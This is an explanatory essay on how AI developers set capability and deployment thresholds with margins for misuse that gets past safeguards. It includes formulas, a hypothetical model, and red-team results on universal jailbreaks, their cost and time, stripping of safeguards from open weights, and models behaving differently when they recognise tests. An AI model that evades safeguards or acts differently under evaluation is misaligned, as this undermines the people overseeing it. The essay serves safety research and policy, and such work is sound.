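# Safety margins for undetected misuse in AI capability and deployment thresholds

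## What capability and deployment thresholds are, and why some misuse gets past them

Companies that build the most advanced AI systems, and some of the governments that oversee them, decide in advance how capable a system can be before it needs stronger protections. A capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which the developer must either add such protections or not release the system. A deployment threshold is a condition that a system must meet before the developer releases it in a given way, such as to the general public. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve company policies it compared in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The abilities that come up most often are help with biological weapons or cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

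Misuse is when a person uses an AI system to do harm on purpose, for example to develop weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Developers' protections stop much of this misuse but not all of it, and nobody notices some of what gets through. A limit that assumes every attempt will fail is therefore set in the wrong place. Distinguishing the several things that people call "the threshold" helps explain why.

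### Harm level, capability threshold, trigger, safeguards

The harm level is the amount of expected harm, taking into account both likelihood and severity, that a regulator or developer has declared intolerable. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) calls this limit a risk threshold and takes examples from older industries. Under US aviation rules, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In British nuclear regulation, a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable.

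AI thresholds are less complete. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define a catastrophic risk as one that materially contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars in damage. This definition sets a threshold for the severity of harm but not for its probability.

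A capability threshold is a proxy for the harm level. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets one at the point where a model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats. "Counterfactual" refers to uplift, which is how much an AI system raises a person's chance of causing harm compared with having no such system. Developers use different baselines for uplift. In the policies that METR quotes, OpenAI compares the model with the tools available in 2021, while Google DeepMind compares it with a world without generative AI.

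To decide whether a model has reached a capability threshold, developers rely on a trigger, which is a test result that sets off a response. They usually place the trigger below the threshold, under names such as "alert threshold" or "early warning". Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written at the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, use "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes and "yellow lines" for earlier warnings. The main reason for this gap is under-elicitation, which is testing that fails to bring out everything a model can do. Testers run out of time or lack the tools that a determined user would build. A newer difficulty, described by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, is that models increasingly recognise some tasks as tests and behave differently on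 them than in real use.

Once the trigger fires, the developer must apply safeguards, which are measures that stop or discourage misuse. Some change the model itself, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests. Others work outside the model, such as classifiers that screen inputs and outputs, identity checks on customers, and bans on abusive accounts. Residual risk is the expected harm that remains with the safeguards in place.

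The statement "the model is below the threshold" can refer to almost any point in this chain. It can mean that the model's test score was low, that the developer has good reason to think the model lacks the ability, or that the developer has estimated the harm and found it tolerable. The first claim is the weakest, because a model that is able to help with something intolerable can still score below the trigger if the testing was poor.

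### Why developers measure capability, and what that misses

Koessler and colleagues say that a limit on harm would be more principled than a limit on capability if harm is what matters, but that it is harder to apply in practice. There are few past incidents to learn from, so estimates of AI risk rely on modelling and expert judgement. Risk analysis is least reliable for rare, very large events, which are the ones that worry people most. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do and how customers use them, and governments, which have intelligence on who might want to cause an attack and how well equipped they are. A capability test, in which the developer sets the model a range of tasks and records how it does, avoids most of these problems.

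(Computing power used in training is easier still to measure, and EU law uses it as a first filter for models that deserve scrutiny. It says even less about harm than capability does.)

Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend a compromise in which companies first state a risk threshold, then work out which level of capability would breach it. To do this, companies would use a risk model, which maps the pathways from a capability to a harm. Day to day, they should rely mainly on the capability threshold. While risk estimates remain this unreliable, companies should use the risk threshold to help set the capability threshold, but not as the only basis for it.

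The proxy leaves out nearly everything about the people who might misuse the model and the society they might harm. Koessler and colleagues list the number of malicious actors, their capacity, their willingness to use the model, and how well prepared society is. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly writes in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that capability thresholds alone can miss how people use a system after release. Tse and colleagues conclude that the same capability can be tolerable or intolerable depending on how resilient the society receiving it is.

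Capability is used as a proxy for risk, but it can overstate or understate that risk. Companies setting capability thresholds have mostly asked whether an ability could lead to large-scale harm and paid less attention to how likely that harm is. According to Koessler and colleagues, this can make a threshold too strict, since attackers may never get hold of the model. Undetected misuse can make a threshold too lenient, because it gives the ability to people the developer believes it has shut out.

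Whether a model crosses a threshold also depends on how the threshold is worded. In the 2025 policies, OpenAI's "High" threshold for cyber risk described what a model can do, such as automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. Google DeepMind's threshold described a result, which was enough uplift in high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm at severe scale. Anterola and colleagues interpret the two as addressing roughly the same danger, but note that a model could meet OpenAI's condition without meeting Google DeepMind's.

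### How harmful use escapes

Users sometimes get past a model's safeguards with a jailbreak, an input that gets the model to give help the safeguards are meant to refuse. Bengio and colleagues cite a crowd-sourced effort that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models, and they judged at the start of 2026 that the success rate of attempts to bypass safeguards had been falling but remained relatively high. To find such weaknesses before release, developers engage a red team, a group of people who try to get past the safeguards. The results give a first estimate of the evasion rate, the share of misuse attempts that get past the safeguards. This share is much harder to know in real use because nobody can count all the attempts. The provider may also discover a bypass after it happens, perhaps a day later, and close the account, but whether this helps depends on how much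 the user had already learned.

Other misuse looks like ordinary use, so it never triggers a safeguard, even one that works as intended. Koessler and colleagues give the example of a model that helps chemists develop medicines but might also help a terrorist develop a toxin. The chemists and the terrorist may ask much the same questions, in which case the provider's records show only another customer interested in chemistry. Bengio and colleagues note that providers can watch for signs of malicious use and cut people off, but that some forms of misuse are difficult to detect and enforcement can get in the way of useful research. Misuse that looks like ordinary use is the hardest kind to measure, because counts of blocked requests and banned accounts don't include it.

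Finally, the model itself can leave the provider's control. Anyone who has its weights, the numbers it learned in training, can run it without the provider, and some developers publish the weights on purpose. After that, as Tse and colleagues explain, the developer can no longer observe who uses the model or trace an abuse to its source, and others can undo the safety training with modest effort. One competent group can do this and share the result with users who lack the skill.

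Attackers can also steal a model's weights. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented case as of December 2025, though they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers. A model can also be partially copied through distillation, in which a new model learns to imitate the outputs of a stronger one. The original provider's filters and monitors run on its own servers, so they don't cover stolen or distilled copies. The evasion rate is not meaningful for these copies because they may have no safeguards to evade.

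A separate problem is that developers may avoid the limit themselves. They usually run the tests and write the risk estimates, and Koessler and colleagues warn that a risk threshold gives them an incentive to report artificially low numbers. Many companies rely on internal tests that outsiders cannot check. Anterola and colleagues argue that if one of these companies adopts a weaker trigger, its competitors come under pressure to match it.

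Stricter limits do little to stop developers from manipulating test results. If a regulator lowers the permitted score by ten points, a developer who controls the test can lower its model's measured score to match. The remedy is outside verification, with consequences for developers who fail it, but Bengio and colleagues reported in early 2026 that no standardised external audits existed. Undetected misuse by users is a different problem, because honest developers face it too and can allow for it in advance.

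### One invented model, from test to release

The allowance is called a margin, which is the gap deliberately left between the limit in force and the point where harm would become intolerable. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for one. The margin can go in several places, and the easiest way to see them is to follow one model through the chain. This example uses an imaginary model, Tern, with made-up numbers.

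Tern's developer has declared a harm level it will not exceed, which is an added one-in-1,000 chance per year of an attack that kills over fifty people. Its analysts build a risk model and conclude that a public model without safeguards would reach this level once it could solve 80 out of 100 difficult laboratory problems in a test set. Their estimate depends on guesses about how many people would attempt an attack and how competently, so the developer sets its capability threshold at 70, which leaves a ten-point margin for errors in the risk model.

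The trigger is lower still, at 60. This margin allows for under-elicitation and gives the developer time, because safeguards take months to build and models improve between tests. Halfway through training, Tern scores 63. This does not show that it has reached 70, but the developer starts building safeguards anyway. Several real developers acted similarly in 2025, applying stronger safeguards because they could not rule out that a new model had crossed a threshold.

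The finished Tern scores 85, well past the threshold. The analysts now estimate that if the public could use the model without safeguards, the chance of an attack would be one in 100 per year, ten times the harm level. The case for release therefore depends on the safeguards. A red team makes 500 attempts to get forbidden help and succeeds in ten, an evasion rate of 2 per cent.

Bengio and colleagues give reasons not to take that figure at face value. A red team's results can depend on its members, the number of rounds it gets and the tools it has, and a failure to find problems does not mean that the risk is low. The team also did not imitate the patient user whose requests look like honest research. The developer therefore doubles the rate to 4 per cent, which adds another, fairly crude margin.

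If risk is proportional to the evasion rate, an evasion rate of 4 per cent leaves a residual risk of one in 2,500 per year. Tern passes, because the developer's deployment threshold for a public interface is one in 2,000. That threshold is half the level the developer regards as intolerable, and the gap between the two is also a margin, meant to cover anything left out of the analysis. If the true evasion rate were 10 per cent, Tern's residual risk would reach the intolerable level of one in 1,000. That rate is some way above what the red team measured, but it is conceivable.

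The remaining factor is the release condition, which is how the developer makes the model available: internal use, vetted users, a public interface or downloadable weights. If the weights are downloadable, the developer can count on its safeguards for little or no protection, so the estimate returns to about one in 100. It could be higher, since Anterola and colleagues expect open weights to create more exposure than a public interface, as people copy the model, modify it and build it into other tools. This is why Tse and colleagues want triggers set more conservatively for open-weight models. The same reasoning applies if someone steals the weights, so the estimate of one in 2,500 holds only while the developer keeps them secure.

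The developer rules out publishing the weights. It may also choose a narrower release than its own estimate permits, and give vetted laboratories access to Tern a few months before everyone else. Z.AI did something similar with its GLM-5.3 model. According to Tse and colleagues, the model went first to vetted security partners, then to a broader group of users, and became downloadable only after the safety evaluations were complete. The order matters because a developer can still restrict a model that runs on its own servers, but can't recall weights once they are published.

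## How undetected misuse changes where a limit should sit

The imaginary model Tern stayed below its harm level at an evasion rate of 4 per cent and reached it at 10 per cent. A short formula gives both results, and solving it for capability instead of risk gives the most capable model that a developer can release behind safeguards of a given quality.

### The formula and the limit it gives

The residual risk from a model of capability c is

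R(c) = N × e × p(c) × h

where N is the number of misuse attempts a year, e is the evasion rate, p(c) is the chance that an attempt succeeds once it has got past the safeguards, and h is the harm from one success. The limit is the highest c at which R(c) stays at or below the harm level, T.

Published risk models use products similar to this one. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) multiply attempts, damage and chance of success, and require the result to stay below a threshold. They treat safeguards as extra time a misuser has to spend, not as a share of attempts blocked. Anterola and colleagues multiply number, chance and harm for each route to an attack, then add the results. Both subtract the harm people would have done without AI, so p(c) here means only the extra chance of success the model provides.

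An attempt is a whole project rather than a single request, and Clymer and colleagues count only projects on which someone spends more than two weeks. A user whom the model refuses can try again, so e has to include everyone who eventually gets through. In Tern's case, 100 attempts a year, each with an extra one-in-10,000 chance, would produce the one-in-100 annual risk that its analysts estimated for the model without safeguards.

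If the evasion rate e is zero, R(c) is zero at every level of capability and no model is too dangerous to release. A developer who treats its safeguards as perfect is assuming this. If e is one, the safeguards stop nobody, and the limit is c₀, the same as for an unprotected model. For values in between, the limit is the capability at which p, a misuser's chance of success, is 1/e times its value at c₀. If e is one in 20, for example, the model can give a misuser 20 times the chance of success that would be tolerable in an unprotected model.

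Converting that into a distance requires an assumption about how fast harm rises with capability. Suppose, for illustration, that it rises tenfold with each step. The limit then lies log₁₀(1/e) steps above c₀, so an evasion rate of 1 per cent puts the limit two steps above c₀. If the developer releases a model at that level and the true rate is 5 per cent, harm is five times T. The limit should have been about 1.3 steps above c₀, so the missing margin is log₁₀(5), or about 0.7 of a step.

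| True evasion rate | Limit, in steps above c₀ | Harm from a model released two steps above c₀ |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 100 × T |
| 10% | 1 | 10 × T |
| 5% | 1.3 | 5 × T |
| 1% | 2 | T |
| 0.1% | 3 | 0.1 × T |
| 0% | no limit | 0 |

The size of the missing margin depends on the ratio between the true rate and the assumed one. A developer who assumes 10 per cent when the true rate is 50 per cent sets the limit 0.7 of a step too high. This is a problem for developers with good safeguards, whose rates are low, because an error of four percentage points matters much more at 1 per cent than at 50 per cent.

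The tenfold step is a unit of measurement, not a finding about AI, so its practical importance depends on how much progress it takes to move up one step. Tern's risk without safeguards rose tenfold between 80 and 85 problems solved, so 0.7 of a step on that test is three or four problems. If developers moved up one step a year, 0.7 of a step would be about eight months of progress.

Harm could plausibly rise this steeply. Anterola and colleagues treat an attack as a series of stages that must all succeed, so its chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. In a four-stage attack, raising the chance at every stage from 30 to 53 per cent makes the attack nearly ten times as likely to succeed.

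Capability can also raise N and h, which the formula holds fixed. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) compares nine attack scenarios and finds that AI adds to risk through the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage, and that no one factor dominates. The paper advises against using its exact numbers for decisions. For example, if a step in capability doubled the attempts, doubled the damage and multiplied the chance of success by 2.5, harm would rise tenfold even though no single factor had changed much.

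### When misusers react

So far we have assumed that misusers are interchangeable, try a fixed number of times, and give up when a safeguard stops them. Real misusers may stay away, go elsewhere, or differ in skill, and each of these changes where the limit should sit.

Clymer and colleagues also assume that the number of attempts a year stays fixed however good the safeguards are, but people who expect to fail may not try. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) borrow a distinction from military strategy between deterrence by denial, which makes an act harder to carry out, and deterrence by punishment, which worsens the consequences for the person who does it. Better detection can deter in both ways. If N falls in proportion to e, residual risk falls with the square of e, and an evasion rate of 1 per cent permits four steps above c₀ instead of two.

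Deterrence therefore raises the limit, but it makes a mistake about e more harmful. Suppose a developer relies on those four steps, and people learn that the true evasion rate is 5 per cent. Five times as many people try and five times the share of them evade detection, so harm is 25 times T and the missing margin doubles to 1.4 steps.

*What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (2026) models a company that copies a rival's AI by collecting its outputs. The more the company copies, the more likely the rival is to notice, and a company that gets caught pays a penalty and has to leave the market. In this model, a penalty of limited size is enough to deter all copying.

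The result probably applies poorly to people planning an attack. A company has a name, assets and a market to lose, while an anonymous user with a disposable account has very little. An attacker may also need only a few requests, too few for the rising chance of detection to matter. Anderljung and Hazell (2023) point out in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* that detection often works best when few people know how it works, or even that it exists, just as speed cameras lose much of their effect once drivers know where they are. But hidden detection can't deter anyone who doesn't suspect it is there. It seems safer to leave deterrence out of the calculation unless the developer checks identities and has some evidence that attempts have fallen.

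Other misusers will not give up but will try a different model. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out Google DeepMind's approach, acknowledge that if only one developer adds protections, an adversary can switch to a less secure system. How this displacement moves the limit depends on what T covers:

- If T caps the total harm from all AI models, misuse of the other model uses up part of the allowance, and the limit on this one becomes stricter. If the other model takes total harm above T by itself, no limit on this one can bring it back down.
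- If T caps only the harm that this model adds, the limit becomes looser, because a misuser who gets past the safeguards gains only the difference between the two models.

The limit can loosen only slightly unless the other model is nearly as capable. Suppose anyone can use an unprotected model one step above c₀, which causes harm of 10 × T. A second model, two steps above c₀ with an evasion rate of 1 per cent, then adds harm of 0.9 × T instead of T, so its developer could raise the limit by about 0.04 of a step.

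Multiplying an average evasion rate by an average chance of success is correct only if the two are unrelated, and someone clever enough to get past a safeguard may well be better at carrying out an attack. If nine in ten misusers are novices, of whom 0.5 per cent evade the safeguards, and the rest are skilled, of whom 5.5 per cent do, the average evasion rate is 1 per cent. If the skilled misusers are also ten times as likely to succeed once through, the true harm is about three times what the averages imply, and the limit should be half a step lower.

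Deterrence can strengthen this effect, since it presumably drives away the least committed people first. N falls, but those who remain are more skilled on average, so risk falls proportionally less than the number of attempts.

Clymer and colleagues avoid the problem by restricting their argument to novices, whom they define as people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. They also require a red team more competent than the novices it stands in for. The developer must then also defend the claim that the model poses no serious risk by helping anyone else.

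A correlation between evasion and skill does not always increase the risk a model adds, because skilled attackers may need the model less. In that case, the model adds little to their chance of success, even though their total chance is high. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* finds no consistent pattern across its scenarios, where AI sometimes helps weaker attackers more and sometimes stronger ones. This correlation is therefore a reason for a stricter limit in most cases, but nobody can say in general how much stricter.

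The formula still works for the worst harms, where a single success far exceeds T, because T is an expected harm and an unlikely enough catastrophe can fall below it. Tern's harm level was a one-in-1,000 chance a year of a mass-casualty attack. With 100 attempts a year and an evasion rate of 1 per cent, an average of one attempt a year evades detection, so that attempt's chance of success must be at most one in 1,000.

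A developer cannot rely on experience to correct a mistake about the risk. Ten years without an attack are 99 per cent likely at the tolerable level of risk and still about 90 per cent likely at ten times that level, so they give the developer almost no evidence of which level applies. Detecting a misuser afterwards may not help either. Clymer and colleagues say their argument is hard to make where a small number of requests can cause significant harm, and they leave open the problem of threats that unfold too fast for the developer to respond.

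Regulators may also want to treat one very large disaster as worse than many small ones that do the same total harm. Koessler and colleagues note that regulators who set risk thresholds for deaths more often use several pairs of likelihood and severity than a single expected value, and can plot these pairs as a line on a graph of frequency against number of deaths. If a regulator draws the line so that an event with ten times the deaths must be 100 times rarer, a tenfold rise in h lowers the limit by two steps instead of the one step given by the simple formula.

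### Better detection, less capability or less damage

A developer that has released a model two steps above c₀, and then finds that the evasion rate is 5 per cent, has to cut expected harm by four-fifths. It can improve detection until the rate is back at 1 per cent, or reduce the capability on offer by 0.7 of a step. Reducing the damage from a successful attack to a fifth would also work, but that usually requires action by other people. In theory these options are equivalent, and they can be combined. For example, halving both the evasion rate and the damage leaves harm at 1.25 × T, and reducing capability by a tenth of a step removes the excess.

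Improving detection is usually the quickest option, because the developer can do it on its own servers without anyone else's cooperation. It also leaves the model fully useful to customers who aren't wrongly blocked. But a better classifier does little about misuse that looks like ordinary work, and nothing about stolen or published weights. The gain may also be temporary. Clymer and colleagues expect the effectiveness of safeguards to change after release, as many more people look for ways around them and share what they find. The developer in their hypothetical example therefore keeps testing for as long as the model is in use.

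A capability limit constrains even undetected misusers, because someone who gets past every safeguard can still obtain only what the model is able to do. This is a large advantage against catastrophic misuse, but developers cannot lower a finished model's ability by a precise amount, such as 0.7 of a step. Shah and colleagues write that removing a dangerous ability would be ideal, but that it has remained technically elusive and may damage beneficial uses too much. In practice, restricting capability often means withholding the new model or offering an older one, which also restricts legitimate users, a problem Anderljung and Hazell call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff.

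Anderljung and Hazell think restrictions on capability are most justified where later defences are weak, the potential harm is large and a targeted restriction is available. Chemical weapons are one of their examples. In 2021 two researchers showed that a drug-discovery system, run for a few hours on an old laptop, could produce a list of more than 40,000 toxic molecules. Defending every possible target against such weapons is hopeless, so it makes sense to intervene early. They add that measures outside AI probably matter more here, such as order screening by chemical synthesis companies. In the formula, order screening lowers the chance of success for every attacker, including those who never used the model.

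Steps that society takes to protect itself also have the widest reach. Clymer and colleagues explain that these steps reduce either the harm from a successful attempt or the chance that an attempt succeeds, rather than making safeguards harder to evade. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of AI-written emails that trick staff into giving away passwords. A company can train its staff to recognise these emails and let fewer people see sensitive files. Against attacks on infrastructure, they suggest spare capacity, plans for rapid repair and compensation for victims. These measures work equally well whether the attacker used a hosted model, a stolen copy or a rival's product, and whether or not anyone detected the misuse.

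A developer cannot order a power company to buy spare transformers, and such work takes years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes current efforts as uneven and largely untested, and says it is uncertain whether AI will help attackers or defenders more. For some weapons there may never be a good defence. Anderljung and Hazell cite nuclear weapons, which are so hard to defend against that governments try to stop them spreading. A developer can reasonably raise its limit to account for existing, tested defences, but not for those it hopes will follow the release.

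The best response depends on the harm. For a hosted model and a moderate harm, improving detection is the obvious first step. When a single success would be catastrophic and would take only a few requests, the developer has to rely more on the capability limit, because it is the only one of the three responses that the developer controls and that still works when detection fails.

### Does more evasion always call for a stricter limit?

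With everything else fixed, a higher e always means a lower limit, if a limit exists. There may be no limit, because p cannot exceed 1. Suppose misusers attempt a petty fraud a million times a year, and each success costs the victim $100. Even if every attempt evaded the safeguards and succeeded, the damage would be $100 million a year. With a harm level of $1 billion a year, this fraud would not justify a capability limit at any evasion rate, although it might justify other measures.

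Open-weight models are the opposite extreme. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that users can strip the safeguards from these models at minimal cost, so a cautious developer should set e to one, its maximum. Even that may understate the harm, because Anterola and colleagues multiply expected harm by a factor that is one for a public interface and can be higher for open weights. If publishing the weights tripled the harm that an unprotected hosted model would do, the limit would be about half a step below c₀.

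The more serious objection is that limiting one provider achieves little if an equivalent model is available elsewhere. If the alternative is just as capable and has no safeguards, a misuser gains nothing by evading this provider's safeguards, so the model adds no harm whatever its evasion rate. Close substitutes exist. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites an August 2025 OpenAI comparison in which the company's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below its frontier closed model on practical knowledge relevant to biological risk. Leading open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well.

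Tse and colleagues accept that an open model adds minimal risk if it only reproduces abilities that are already cheap and accessible. However, they say that most current evaluations do not systematically compare models with what is already available, so developers often lack evidence to support a claim that their model adds nothing. A comparison on release day can also miss later developments. They give the example of DeepSeek-R1, whose stronger reasoning made misuse more practical if users could get past its safeguards.

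At least one company has written the objection into its policy. In April 2025 OpenAI said that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's reasoning that such a release would raise the baseline risk and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could reduce it. As conditions for any adjustment, OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. OpenAI may drop it, since the company was rewriting the whole framework by August 2026, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework,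 Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

Reasoning from rivals' releases is weak because each release can raise the baseline for the next. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" scenario, in which small additions to risk accumulate until the total is unacceptable, and says that companies or regulators must first set a stable level of tolerable risk. Suppose ten developers each release a model that adds slightly less than T to the harm from the models before it. Each model passes a test that limits added harm to T, but together they add nearly ten times T.

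The objection also doesn't excuse the leading developer. If its model is a full step ahead of every substitute, it gains only the 0.04 of a step calculated above, so a higher evasion rate still calls for a stricter limit. A limit adopted only by a developer that is catching up does much less. It may still help, since not every misuser will find a substitute or manage to run it, and Anderljung and Hazell argue that reducing the number of people able to cause harm is worthwhile even if some get round the restriction. But a shared limit, or work to reduce the damage, would probably do more.

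Even a limit set by the leading developer becomes less effective as others catch up. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that training GPT-3 in 2020 cost at least $4.6 million in computing, and note that two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models using more computing power than GPT-3. A capability limit at the frontier therefore provides a delay, and its value depends largely on whether anyone uses the time to make a successful attack less damaging.

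## Measuring how much misuse gets past safeguards

A developer has to estimate the evasion rate, first by testing its safeguards before release and later by watching how people use the model. Before release, it knows exactly how many attempts its testers made but has to judge how closely those testers resemble real misusers. After release, the attempts come from real misusers, but nobody knows how many there have been.

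### Three things testers can measure

The simplest measure is the share of harmful requests that the system fulfils. Specialists write a list of requests, testers or automated attackers try to get them answered, and graders count the successes. Clymer and colleagues suggest grading each answer from zero (no help) to one (as much help as the model would give without safeguards). This scale is useful because bypassing the safeguards can make the model's answers worse.

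This share applies to single requests, whereas the evasion rate in the formula applies to whole projects, and the two can differ widely. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company's public account of how it tested the models it released in July, reports that the monitor that screens conversations caught 94.8 per cent of high-risk examples in biology and 80.6 per cent in cybersecurity on a deliberately difficult test set. If the monitor missed 5.2 per cent of a misuser's biology requests, and each miss were independent of the others, a misuser who needed a single answer and could ask 20 times would have about a 66 per cent chance of getting at least one request past it. The chance would be almost zero if the misuser needed 20 different answers and lost the account the first time the monitor caught a request.

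OpenAI thinks a person trying to make a biological weapon would probably need repeated, tailored help over many steps, and that a serious cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. The company therefore worries less about a single harmful answer than about a universal jailbreak, which works on many different requests, so a misuser doesn't have to design a new bypass for each one. Testers check whether a bypass is universal by trying it on a range of requests and confirming that the model is still as capable as it was without the bypass.

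Testers also record how long an expert takes to find the first working bypass. Account bans complicate the timing, because a tester who kept losing accounts would spend most of the day opening new ones. Clymer and colleagues propose letting testers keep their accounts, with the developer telling them when it would have banned them and adding the resulting delay to their recorded time. A separate team estimates that delay by trying to get round the identity checks. The developer then has a curve for each tester, showing requests fulfilled against time spent, which it can use in a risk estimate.

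### Results from 2025 and 2026

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has specialists who pose as attackers and try to get answers that break a company's policies. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, the specialists found a universal jailbreak in every system they tested. The answers they got this way were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

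The effort needed to break safeguards has risen, at least in some areas. The institute compared two systems released six months apart and found that an expert needed 10 minutes to break the first and more than seven hours to break the second, about 40 times as long. The comparison covers only two systems and concerns biological misuse, which developers defend against better than almost any other kind. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, a researcher at the institute, gives times of five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content.

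Across the models in a public attack competition, the institute found that differences in capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness. It attributes most of the variation to how much work each company had done on its defences. A developer therefore can't rely on an evasion rate measured on another company's model, or for another kind of misuse on its own model.

OpenAI's recent models show the same mix of improvement and continuing failure. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, which worked on every malicious cyber request in the test. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from verifying how well the final version held up.

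For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of high-end chip time on an automated search for universal jailbreaks. It scored attacks by how many cybersecurity tasks they let an attacker complete with the safeguards on. The best attack it found succeeded on 10 per cent of the tasks. That rate fell to zero after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, but the result applies only to that attack. The institute found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests in every round of its own testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to close the ones it was told about, but the institute expects further testing to find similar ones.

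OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, the more capable model released in September, refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, against 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the earlier family. The failure rate therefore fell from 41 to 8.5 per cent. Comparisons like this can favour the newer model, because developers often build test sets from attacks that worked on the old one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges this for a similar test, where automated attackers wrote the prompts to break earlier models. To check that Astra had not just learned to resist attackers it met in training, OpenAI took half the prompts in that test from an attacker it had kept out of the training data.

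The same card describes a stricter score, under which the model passes only if it gives no harmful help in any of an attacker's n attempts. This better reflects how a persistent misuser behaves. A model that fails 1 per cent of independent attempts would pass a test of 100 attempts only 37 per cent of the time. These tests cover the model's own refusals, without the classifiers and other protections used in deployment.

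Adding up the layers is not straightforward either. On one set of severe biology prompts, the refusal training in GPT-5.6 Sol failed 5.7 per cent of the time. If the monitor misses 5.2 per cent and the two kinds of failure are unrelated, only 0.3 per cent of requests get past both. If the requests that fool the model are also the ones that fool the monitor, the figure is about 5 per cent, some 17 times higher. OpenAI trains the two separately to reduce the overlap, but the card gives no measurement of how much overlap remains. (The two percentages also come from different test sets, so the product is only a rough guide.)

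Outside groups also compare companies. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation FAR.AI tested whether four leading models met a minimum standard, which requires safeguards to withstand common and readily available attacks. Two models withstood every attack tested, but the researchers found a universal jailbreak for each of the other two, at a cost of less than $300 each.

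All these testers chose their own requests, attackers and definitions of success, so their numbers cannot be combined into one estimate. The UK AI Security Institute published *Principles for safeguard evaluation* in February 2025 to make such tests more uniform. Under these principles, a developer should state what its safeguards must prevent and which attackers they must stop, list the safeguards, gather evidence that they work, and plan regular reassessments. It should then decide whether the evidence and the plan are enough. Third parties should either gather some of the evidence or check the developer's own. Stating the attackers is probably the most useful step for anyone setting a margin, because a 2 per cent evasion rate is hard to interpret without knowing whether the attackers were students or professional hackers.

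### What a clean test rules out

If a red team makes 300 attempts to evade a safeguard and all of them fail, a true evasion rate of up to about 1 per cent is still plausible at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence. With a rate of 1 per cent, the chance of 300 failures would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. At that rate, about 100 of 10,000 real attempts would succeed.

Statisticians have a shortcut for this, the rule of three: after n independent attempts without a success, the highest plausible rate is about 3/n.

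| Independent attempts without a success | Highest plausible evasion rate | Successes at that rate in 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 950 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

Each further step of capability in the earlier example requires an evasion rate ten times lower, and showing that rate takes ten times as many attempts, all of which must fail to evade the safeguards. An automated attacker can easily make 30,000 requests. But if each attempt is a project that takes one person more than two weeks, even 300 attempts would take more than 11 years of work. No red team does this, so red teams' evidence about whole projects has to come from short tests and an argument about how those tests relate to longer ones.

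A test that finds some successes also leaves the true success rate uncertain. Tern's red team succeeded in ten of 500 attempts, or 2 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3.4 per cent from chance alone. When Tern's developer doubled the measured rate to 4 per cent, 1.4 percentage points of the increase covered chance, leaving only 0.6 of a point for any other errors in the test.

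A bound also applies only to the kind of attack that the testers tried. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models that resisted every attack in FAR.AI's comparison, yet the UK AI Security Institute had broken its safeguards in every round of testing before launch. These results are compatible because OpenAI had worked to close the institute's bypasses before FAR.AI's comparison, and FAR.AI used common attacks, whereas the institute had inside information about the safeguards. Timm and colleagues warn that a clean result does not guarantee security. FAR.AI's summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), reports that its testers found no universal jailbreak for these two models below an estimated cost of $14,000. That estimate is more informative than calling the models secure, but $14,000 is a small sum for a determined group.

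### When one bypass serves everyone

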